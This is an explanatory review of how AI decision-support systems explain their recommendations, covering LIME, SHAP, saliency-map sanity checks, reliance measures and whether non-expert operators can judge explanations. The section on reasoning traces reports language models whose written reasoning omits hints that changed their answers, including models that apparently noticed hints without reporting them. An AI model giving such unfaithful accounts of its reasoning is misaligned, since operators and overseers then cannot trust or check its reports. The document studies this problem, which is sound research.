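# Explanations from AI decision-support systems and whether non-expert users can judge their reliability

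## What explanations are for and how their help is measured

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or predicts while a person formally makes the decision. Doctors use such systems to find tumours in scans, courts to estimate whether an offender will be arrested again, banks to assess loans, and armed forces to pick out vehicles in aerial images. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and accepts, rejects or changes it. Most of these systems now use machine learning, in which developers fit a very large number of numerical parameters to past examples instead of writing the rules that lead to an output. Nobody can tell by reading those parameters why an image received a particular label. Many systems therefore display an explanation next to the recommendation.

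According to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the central promise of keeping a person in the loop is that the person will follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. People often do neither reliably. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in a report on human oversight (EDPS, 2025) that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself produce better outcomes. Explanations are supposed to help by giving the operator grounds for telling good advice from bad. The EDPS lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight among the assumptions its report examines. It is right to examine that belief, because whether explanations help depends on what the operator already knows.

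The idea of a program explaining its advice dates from the 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules written down from specialists) that advised physicians on bacterial infections. A physician could type WHY to see the rule that led MYCIN to request a test result, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were accurate, because MYCIN did apply those rules. But William Clancey, who tried to teach medical students with the rules, argued in the early 1980s that they left out the medical knowledge that justified them, and a reader without that knowledge could follow the reasoning but not judge it. The neural networks that took over most recognition tasks in the 2010s contain no such rules. In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the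 US military, announced a programme on explainable AI (XAI). From 2017 to 2021 it paid research teams to build models that users, including intelligence analysts, could understand and trust to the right degree. Researchers have tested far less on users than they have built. *Explicating the trust process*, a 2025 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cites counts in which fewer than 1% of XAI studies involved people using the explanations.

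### Kinds of explanation

In a hypothetical case, a system labels a truck in an aerial image as a missile launcher and highlights a shape on the truck's roof. The operator who must accept or reject the label has no training in reading such images.

The highlighted shape is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The scores usually appear as a heat map on an image and as highlighted words in a text. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a common method called LIME. It repeatedly hides parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes.

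The system could instead show similar past cases, such as the three earlier images of launchers that most resemble the truck. The operator then has to work out whether the truck resembles them in its launching equipment or only in its paint and the angle of the sun. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the label would have been "lorry" if the roof had been bare. The system could also give written reasons, such as "launch rail on the roof, four axles, parked under trees". A second model often writes this text, and Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* that a model built to explain another model introduces errors of its own.

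A display of source data gives the operator the full-resolution image, the time and the sensor, and perhaps yesterday's picture of the same field. This helps the operator make an independent judgement but doesn't explain the system, and people seem to use it differently from an explanation. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who drew on the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who drew on its explanation reported relying more. The associations were small and don't show which way the influence ran, since sceptical people may look at the evidence more often.

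A confidence score, such as "91%" beside the label, estimates how likely the label is to be right but gives no reason for it. If the developers have calibrated the score well, about 91 of every 100 labels with that score will be right. An operator can use this information without knowing anything about missile launchers, whereas a heat map is less useful to someone who cannot interpret the shape. However, the score does not show which labels are wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that a simple indicator of confidence may help people adjust their reliance, and that the evidence on explanations was inconclusive.

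People who better adjust how much they rely on a system do not always make better decisions. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, but their final decisions were no more accurate because they and the system made mistakes on the same cases. The paper also reports an experiment in which stating the system's accuracy raised trust even when the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

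### Right, faithful and sound

An operator looking at the highlighted truck may want to know whether the label is right, whether the explanation is faithful (it correctly describes what led the system to its output), and whether the explanation is sound (what it claims about the world is true and supports the recommendation). The claim about the world is implicit in a heat map (this shape is a sign of a launcher) and explicit in a written reason. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

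Suppose the truck belongs to a building firm and the shape on its roof is a folded crane. The system has misclassified the crane as a launch rail, and the heat map correctly shows that the output depended on the crane's pixels. The explanation is faithful even though the recommendation is wrong. For a trained image analyst, who sees the crane and rejects the label, the explanation is about as useful as it could be. An untrained operator sees a long metal object on a vehicle labelled a missile launcher, and may well take the highlighting as proof.

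Suppose the truck is a launcher, but the highlighted shape is a ventilation cover that many ordinary army lorries also carry. The recommendation is right, but the explanation is unsound. The heat map may still be faithful. Perhaps most of the launchers in the training images came from one unit whose vehicles all had that cover, so the system learned to respond to it. An analyst who noticed this would accept the label for other reasons and distrust the next one. An operator who checks only whether the label proved right would miss the fault, and the system could later mislabel a supply lorry with the same cover as a launcher.

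The opposite mismatch, a sound but unfaithful explanation, is harder to see. Suppose the system labels a launcher correctly and highlights its launch rail, but the background actually caused the output, perhaps a type of clearing where launchers often stood in the training images. Even an expert couldn't detect this from the screen, and researchers have shown that explanations can be unfaithful in practice.

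Most experiments have looked only at wrong advice. Morrison and colleagues drew attention to wrong explanations that accompany right advice, which people may be likely to miss. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, cites earlier research showing that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. For example, an operator who already suspected a launcher has little reason to examine the ventilation cover.

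Finally, an explanation is plausible if it seems convincing to the person reading it. Plausibility is the only one of these properties that an untrained operator can observe directly, and a plausible explanation may lack any of the others.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Calling an operator "experienced" can mean that they have domain expertise or that they have system knowledge. Domain expertise is trained knowledge of the subject of the decision, here the reading of aerial images, and it enables someone to recognise a crane. System knowledge is knowledge of how this particular system was built and tested, and of where it fails. An engineer who took part in the trials may not know what a launch rail looks like from above and still know that the system mistakes cranes for launchers on one image in ten, which is a good reason to doubt the label.

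General familiarity with AI is neither of these. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, or who has taken a course on neural networks, has no special grounds for an opinion about the truck, but does have expectations. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) treats these as general beliefs that a user holds before using a particular system. One is a tendency to trust machines in general. Another, the "perfect automation schema", combines high expectations with the view that a machine should be abandoned after a single error. The paper proposes that such beliefs matter most when the user has little information about the system, and that their influence fades as the user receives more. It may not fade much for an operator who cannot interpret the information on the screen.

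A non-expert is an operator without domain expertise in the decision at hand, whatever their rank or profession. A general can be a non-expert, and so can a heart surgeon reading a mammogram. Morrison and colleagues illustrate the missing knowledge with birdwatching. An ornithologist knows how males and females of a species differ, where the bird lives and when it migrates, and can check the system's answer against this knowledge, while a novice has only the picture and the explanation.

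The Air Force paper also divides the process of explanation into three steps: explainability (what the machine puts out), interpretability (how the user processes it) and understanding (the mental model that results). An explanation can succeed at every step and still leave the operator unable to judge the label. Our operator may understand perfectly that the shape on the roof produced the output, yet not know whether a launcher has that shape.

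### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Usage varies. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases in which the person and system together outperform either one alone, which is a much stricter standard.

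Their measures are more widely useful than their definition. They require the operator to decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. Only cases in which the first decision differs from the advice count. When the operator says "lorry" and the system says "launcher", a change of mind shows reliance on the system. When both say "launcher" from the start, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on anything, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses. For a choice between two answers, that leaves two measures:

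Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the operator was first wrong, received right advice and switched to it ÷ all cases in which the operator was first wrong and received right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the operator was first right, received wrong advice and kept to the first decision ÷ all cases in which the operator was first right and received wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and an operator who scored 1 on both would never rely on the wrong party. But the measures leave out cases where the operator and the system agree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets and found that people and AI disagreed in only about a third of cases. If the operator wrongly guesses "launcher" and the system agrees, the error goes uncorrected and neither measure counts it. This omission matters most for non-experts,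 whose first decision may be little more than a guess.

Signal detection theory offers a second way to measure. David Green and John Swets set out its standard form in 1966 to describe how people detect faint signals in noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the human oversight of AI. For advice-taking, let H be the share of right advice that the operator accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Then

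d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1.

The formulas follow from a model in which each recommendation, together with its explanation, strikes the operator as more or less convincing. These impressions form a bell curve around one average when the advice is right and around a lower average when it is wrong, and the operator accepts any advice that falls above a threshold. If the averages are at +d'/2 and −d'/2 and the threshold is at c, then the shares of right and wrong advice accepted, H and F, satisfy z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c. The distance between the averages in standard deviations, d', measures discrimination, which is how well the operator separates right from wrong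 advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the general case, in which a detector with d' = 0 cannot distinguish signal from noise. The bias c measures general readiness to accept advice, with negative values for an operator who accepts readily and positive values for one who tends to refuse. For simplicity, the model assumes that both curves have the same width, which is not always true.

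An explanation can therefore move the curves apart, so that wrong advice looks less convincing. It can instead make all advice look more convincing, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

### Why accuracy and trust ratings cannot settle the question

In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations about whether a truck is a launcher, 80 are right. Without explanations, the operator accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the operator accepts 85% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Since the only possible answers are "launcher" and "not a launcher", rejecting a wrong recommendation is always a correct decision.

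| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 66 | 74 |
| Discrimination, d' | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.26 | −0.78 |

Accuracy rises by eight points, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the gain. But the operator now catches only 6 of the 20 errors, down from 10, and is no better at telling right advice from wrong. The whole improvement comes from accepting advice more often from a system that is right four times out of five. Another operator could reach the same 74 correct decisions by accepting 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two operators, even though the second would still catch 10 errors and have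 a d' of 0.84.

The problem gets worse if accuracy is the only goal. With a d' of about 0.5 and a system that is right 80% of the time, the threshold that yields the most correct decisions is so low that the operator accepts about 99% of the advice, right or wrong, and is correct about 80% of the time, the same as the system alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the loss from following the system too much or too little from the loss from failing to distinguish when to follow it. In the truck example, the explanations reduce the loss from following the system too little but do not help the operator distinguish the cases.

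Whether the explanations help overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With explanations, the operator wrongly rejects 12 fewer recommendations and wrongly accepts 4 more. That is a net benefit if the two errors are equally harmful, but a net loss if wrongly accepting a recommendation is more than three times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. Someone deciding whether to attack a truck could easily judge it to be well over three times as harmful.

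Real experiments can produce results like those in the invented case. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model and, for half of them, with the influential words highlighted. With highlighting, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. An RSR of 71.9% means that, without highlighting, participants who disagreed with wrong advice switched to it 28.1% of the time, close to the 29.6% rate for right advice. This suggests that the high RSR reflected a general reluctance to switch, rather than an ability to recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it. With highlighting, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time. They may have become better at telling the two apart, but each figure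 has a standard error of about 3 points, so the increase in the gap is hardly larger than its uncertainty.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only feature-based explanations, and a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. A greater readiness to accept advice would produce both differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is closest to the truck example. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants received a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the advice was broken down by type of input. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The effect of explanations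 on acceptance also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence of better discrimination.

Berger and colleagues looked for such an effect across 16 experimental conditions with explanations, with more than 50,000 decisions in total, and found no clear pattern in either discrimination or bias. Their hit and false-alarm rates count only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, so their d' values are not directly comparable with those in the table above. They also show how much accuracy can mislead when people are weak at the task. In one set of hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Accepting more advice would have raised people's accuracy a great deal, even if none of them got better at spotting fake reviews.

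Trust ratings are even further from the question, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A person can follow an adviser without trusting it, or trust it and still overrule it. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the average trust rating was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, while RAIR rose by nine points. Spillner and colleagues found that trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. They showed participants predictions about old Eurovision songs, half of them wrong by design, and gave one group "bogus" explanations, which were fluent ChatGPT text unrelated to how the predictions were made. Fewer people in that group followed the AI, yet the group reported more trust in it. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, so this is weak evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a moderate link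 in the expected direction, with self-reported reliance accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI's advice. Even a perfect link would show only that people who report more trust accept more advice, which the bias c already measures.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and only 8 reported underreliance. Like accuracy, overreliance can mislead when reported alone, because an operator can reduce it to zero by rejecting all of the system's advice.

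Measuring discrimination well also requires many wrong recommendations, but a good system makes few. With 20 wrong recommendations, as in the truck example, an acceptance share of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Experimenters usually solve this by raising the share of wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues used a model with 86% accuracy and selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This measures responses to errors more precisely, but operators may grow more suspicious when half the advice is wrong than when one recommendation in fifty is.

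In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. The results may still not apply to the operator looking at the aerial image, because a lay person judging a book or hotel review can draw on a lifetime of reading, and the operator has no comparable experience.

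## Whether an explanation shows what the system did

An operator who studies the highlighted shape on a truck's roof assumes that the shape affected the label, but it may not have. Since nobody can read a large neural network directly, developers run a second procedure to summarize its calculation. Researchers call these summaries post hoc explanations because the procedure works on a finished system. The summary always leaves something out, and it can include something the system never used.

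### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method behind the highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the system on every copy. Finally it fits a simple model that gives each patch a weight and adds up the weights of the visible patches. The fit makes this quantity as small as possible:

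Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which patches are still visible in it, f(z) is the system's score for the copy, and g(z′) is the simple model's sum. The factor π(z) is smaller for copies that differ more from the original image, so the fit matters most for copies close to it. A cap on the number of patches keeps the result readable, and the operator sees the patches with the largest weights.

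Explanations can uncover faults in a system. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right about 94% of posts held back from training. The explanation method LIME showed that the program depended on words such as "Posting", and a person can see that this is wrong without knowing any theology. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

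But the simple model only approximates the system, and Ribeiro and colleagues name two cases where it must fail. If a system labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. Haze or the type of sensor could have the same effect in an aerial image. A sum of weights also cannot describe a system whose output depends on combinations of patches even among images very close to the original. LIME draws the altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain. The copies also have grey holes, unlike anything in the training data, and the system may respond to the holes.

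SHAP deals with combinations more systematically. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are now the features of the input, and the winnings are the difference between the system's output for this input and its average output. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

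where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output to expect if only the features in S are known. The factorials make the result an average over every order in which the features could become known.

With two features the sum has only two terms, each with a weight of ½. Take a system that looks at the shape on the truck's roof and at the forest clearing around it. Its expected output is 0.10 when neither is known, 0.30 with the roof shape alone, 0.40 with the clearing alone, and 0.90 with both. Then

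φ(roof) = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35

φ(clearing) = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

The shares add up to 0.80, the gap between 0.10 and 0.90. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of scoring features has this property and also meets two conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the operator might want to know that the roof shape adds only 0.20 by itself and 0.50 once the clearing is known, which the 0.35 doesn't show. Most of the roof shape's effect therefore depends on where the truck is parked.

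Calculating v(S) is a more serious difficulty. Most systems cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value, which it can do in two ways. For example, a system might output 1 for a clearing and 0 otherwise, and ignore roofs. Half the training images show a clearing, and the roof shape appears only in those images, and in all of them. The first method fills in what usually accompanies the known features. Knowing the roof shape then implies a clearing, so v(roof) is 1 and each feature receives 0.25. The roof gets half the credit for an output it did not affect. The second method fills in values at random from all the images, so v(roof) is 0.5, the roof receives 0 and the clearing receives 0.5. This result describes the system correctly, but in general the second method requires running the system on combinations that never occurred in training, and the outputs for those may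 be erratic.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the first method and offer the second as an approximation. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the first is hard to estimate in general, and the SHAP software uses the second by default. An operator would not know from a bar chart of scores that there was a choice of method.

### Heat maps that survive the destruction of the model

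Other heat maps are calculated from the network's internal values. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the system's score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Raw gradient maps look like noise, so researchers developed cleaner-looking versions. One of these, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works back through the network and tends to produce crisp outlines of the object.

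In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. If a map shows how the network learned to recognise birds, it should change completely once the weights are random. The plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised.

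In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still produced maps that highlighted plausible parts of the picture. The maps from the methods that failed looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any model or training data.

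Some methods only partly passed the test. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over progressively stronger versions of the image. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it, were soon unrelated to the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

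*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, showing that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the images. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the correct answer, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed a modified test. Calling the method useless would therefore be too strong. But the experimenters could recognise a correct map only because they had built the task themselves, and the paper acknowledges that in general nobody knows what the correct map is.

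Even a faithful heat map leaves out most of what the system did, because it shows which pixels were relevant but not how the network used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents two heat maps of the same photograph, one showing a network's evidence that the photograph contains a Siberian husky and the other its evidence for a flute. The two maps look essentially the same.

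### When explanations conflict

Using several explanation methods, in case one is misleading, can produce conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

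The researchers then measured the conflict by running six common methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on the same predictions. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of earlier offences. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked these features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words in news articles had the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

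Explanations can conflict without any of them being false, because the methods measure different things. If a risk score adds 0.1 for each earlier arrest, the gradient for arrests is 0.1 for every defendant. Under the usual assumption that features are independent, SHAP gives 0.1 times the difference between the defendant's number of arrests and the average, which is zero for a defendant with an average number. Both results are correct, but someone who reads them as "how important arrests were" for that defendant will draw opposite conclusions. Explanations that agree may also misrepresent what the system did. For example, LIME and SHAP both work on images by blanking out patches, so they may share any errors this causes.

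Krishna and colleagues also asked researchers and engineers who understood machine learning which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, an undated description of a project partly funded by the US Air Force, calls current explanation techniques untrustworthy on the whole.

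### Cues that nobody suspected

People often justify explanations by saying that they can expose shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature, such as the word "Posting", that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can do this when the user doesn't know what the shortcut might be.

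Researchers deliberately trained networks to use irrelevant cues as shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of a young child's hand and trained a network to estimate the age of the bones. Other networks learned to respond to a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as defective if adding the cue to an unrelated image changed its answer to the one associated with that cue more than 85% of the time. When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it. Even under these conditions, the maps did not consistently reveal when a network relied on blur. They also highlighted a tag in networks that did not use it.

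Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Some participants learned in advance which kinds of cue might be present. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Defective model, not warned | Defective model, warned |
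|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how much the output depends on a concept the user names beforehand, such as stripes. Only participants who had both these scores and a warning tended to reject the defective model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores still helped somewhat, lowering the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, while the normal model's stayed at 4. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, so they made people warier without helping them tell the two apart.

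*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A researcher can compare a defective model's explanations with a normal model's, but an operator has only one model and has to notice from its explanations alone that something is wrong.

### Reasoning traces

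A language model can explain itself in words. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem before giving a final answer. The trace may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, although it is easy to read it that way.

Researchers usually test this by asking the model a question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the answer changes to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. In the truck example, the hint might be a statement in the request that the brigade expects launchers in the area. If the model would have written "lorry" without that statement, a trace that discusses only axles and roof fittings would be misleading.

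Using this approach, Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that suggested answers systematically shifted models' outputs, but the models' explanations did not mention the suggestions. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hints was longer than reasoning that acknowledged them, so a thorough-looking explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

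Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in about 10,000 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. That rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it was only 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggestion. These rates are higher than Anthropic's, and part of the difference must come from the method, since DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored higher here (74.8%). A second way of classifying the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The figures are evidence that omissions are common, but they don't measure a fixed property of any model.

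The answer that the user sees can also leave out influences that the trace acknowledges. In a simple keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined this more closely and found almost no answers that admitted an influence missing from the trace. An operator who sees only the final answer and its reasons may therefore miss an admission that the developer could find in the logs.

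*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 commercial models in December 2025 and found that their reasoning mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These numbers are not comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect and the model had little reason to mention it. Instructing the models to report hints raised the rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. When asked afterwards, the models answered in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed the hint. Mehta takes this as proof that the models had detected the hint and not reported it, but the answers are weak evidence for that, given how readily the models reported hints that did not exist.

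Some researchers reject the test itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. There is something to this, since any short account omits some causes, and a trace may describe the rest of the process correctly. Young also cites work arguing that traces can help people monitor a model even if they are not fully faithful. For the operator, however, the omitted cause is sometimes the one that decided the label, and nothing in the text gives this away. (How readers respond to such text is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

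### What a subject expert can and cannot check

All these tests checked whether explanations were faithful by experimenting on the models. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled weights and retrained networks, while Anthropic, Young and Mehta ran models on altered questions. None of these researchers established faithfulness by reading an explanation carefully, however much they knew about birds, bones or the subject of the questions.

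Adebayo and colleagues note in their 2022 study that deciding whether a cue is spurious takes domain expertise. A radiologist, for example, knows that a hospital tag has no bearing on the age of a bone. Experts can therefore judge whether an explanation is sound, but they can still miss an unfaithful one, as in the earlier case where the heat map highlighted a launch rail but the system had responded to the clearing. The system may then give the same label to a lorry parked in a similar clearing.

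The false alarms show that an explanation can also make users distrust a system for a fault it does not have. A radiologist who sees a heat map highlight a hospital tag has good reason to distrust the network, but will be wrong if the map is faulty and the network ignored the tag. In both cases, the expert can still examine the X-ray or aerial image and judge the label independently, but cannot tell from the screen whether the system will be right next time.

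Someone with access to the system could check whether an explanation shows what the system did. The engineer can paint out the launch rail, or move the truck from the clearing to a car park, and run the system again to see whether the label changes. Such checks take time and some skill in choosing what to change. They are mostly suited to the period before deployment, and an operator with a queue of images is unlikely to be able to run them. Research cited by Krishna and colleagues has also shown that a developer can make explanations misleading on purpose.

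### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin argues for building models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that if a post hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. So every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. An explanation can also make all the same predictions as the model but use different features to reach them. In US data on reoffending, race correlates with age and criminal record, so a post hoc model could attribute a prediction to race when the original system had used only age and criminal record.

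The explanation of an inherently interpretable model is the calculation itself, so it shows what the model did. One example from Rudin predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts that takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin reports that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model.

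Most of her evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities such as age, and pictures are harder. For pictures, she describes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons determine the output, and the network was roughly as accurate as the opaque one it came from. However, the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so the user can see that it matched one patch with another but not whether it did so because of shape, colour or lighting.

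A faithful explanation also does not make the model sound. As with MYCIN's rules, an operator without domain expertise could follow a readable rule such as "ventilation cover, therefore launcher" and not see the mistake. Rudin accepts that building transparent models takes domain expertise, but using them takes some too. She gives the example of COMPAS, which does not consider how serious the current crime is, and notes that many judges may not know this. A judge could see the omission at once in a transparent model, but only because judges already know that the seriousness of a crime matters. An operator who does not know what an image analyst would look for cannot notice that the model leaves it out.

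A readable model also does not guarantee that people will read it critically. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made participants less able to detect and correct the models' mistakes.

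## How a person checks an explanation without expertise

To catch a mistake using an explanation, an operator has to notice the explanation, understand it, compare it with something they know independently of the system, and act if the two don't match. In the truck example, a trained image analyst looks at the highlighted shape, takes it to be the system's evidence for a missile launcher, recognises it as a folded crane and rejects the label. An untrained operator can fail at any of these steps, and one failure is enough to let a wrong label through.

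### Noticing the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared formats of explanation and found that many participants barely looked at any of them. The 283 participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades and tuition debts. They made a first choice, saw the system's suggestion, and made a final choice. The system was right in 11 of 15 cases. Three of the four groups also saw which data had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

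Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. It was also in the easiest case of the set, where everyone's first choice was correct and the system agreed with it.

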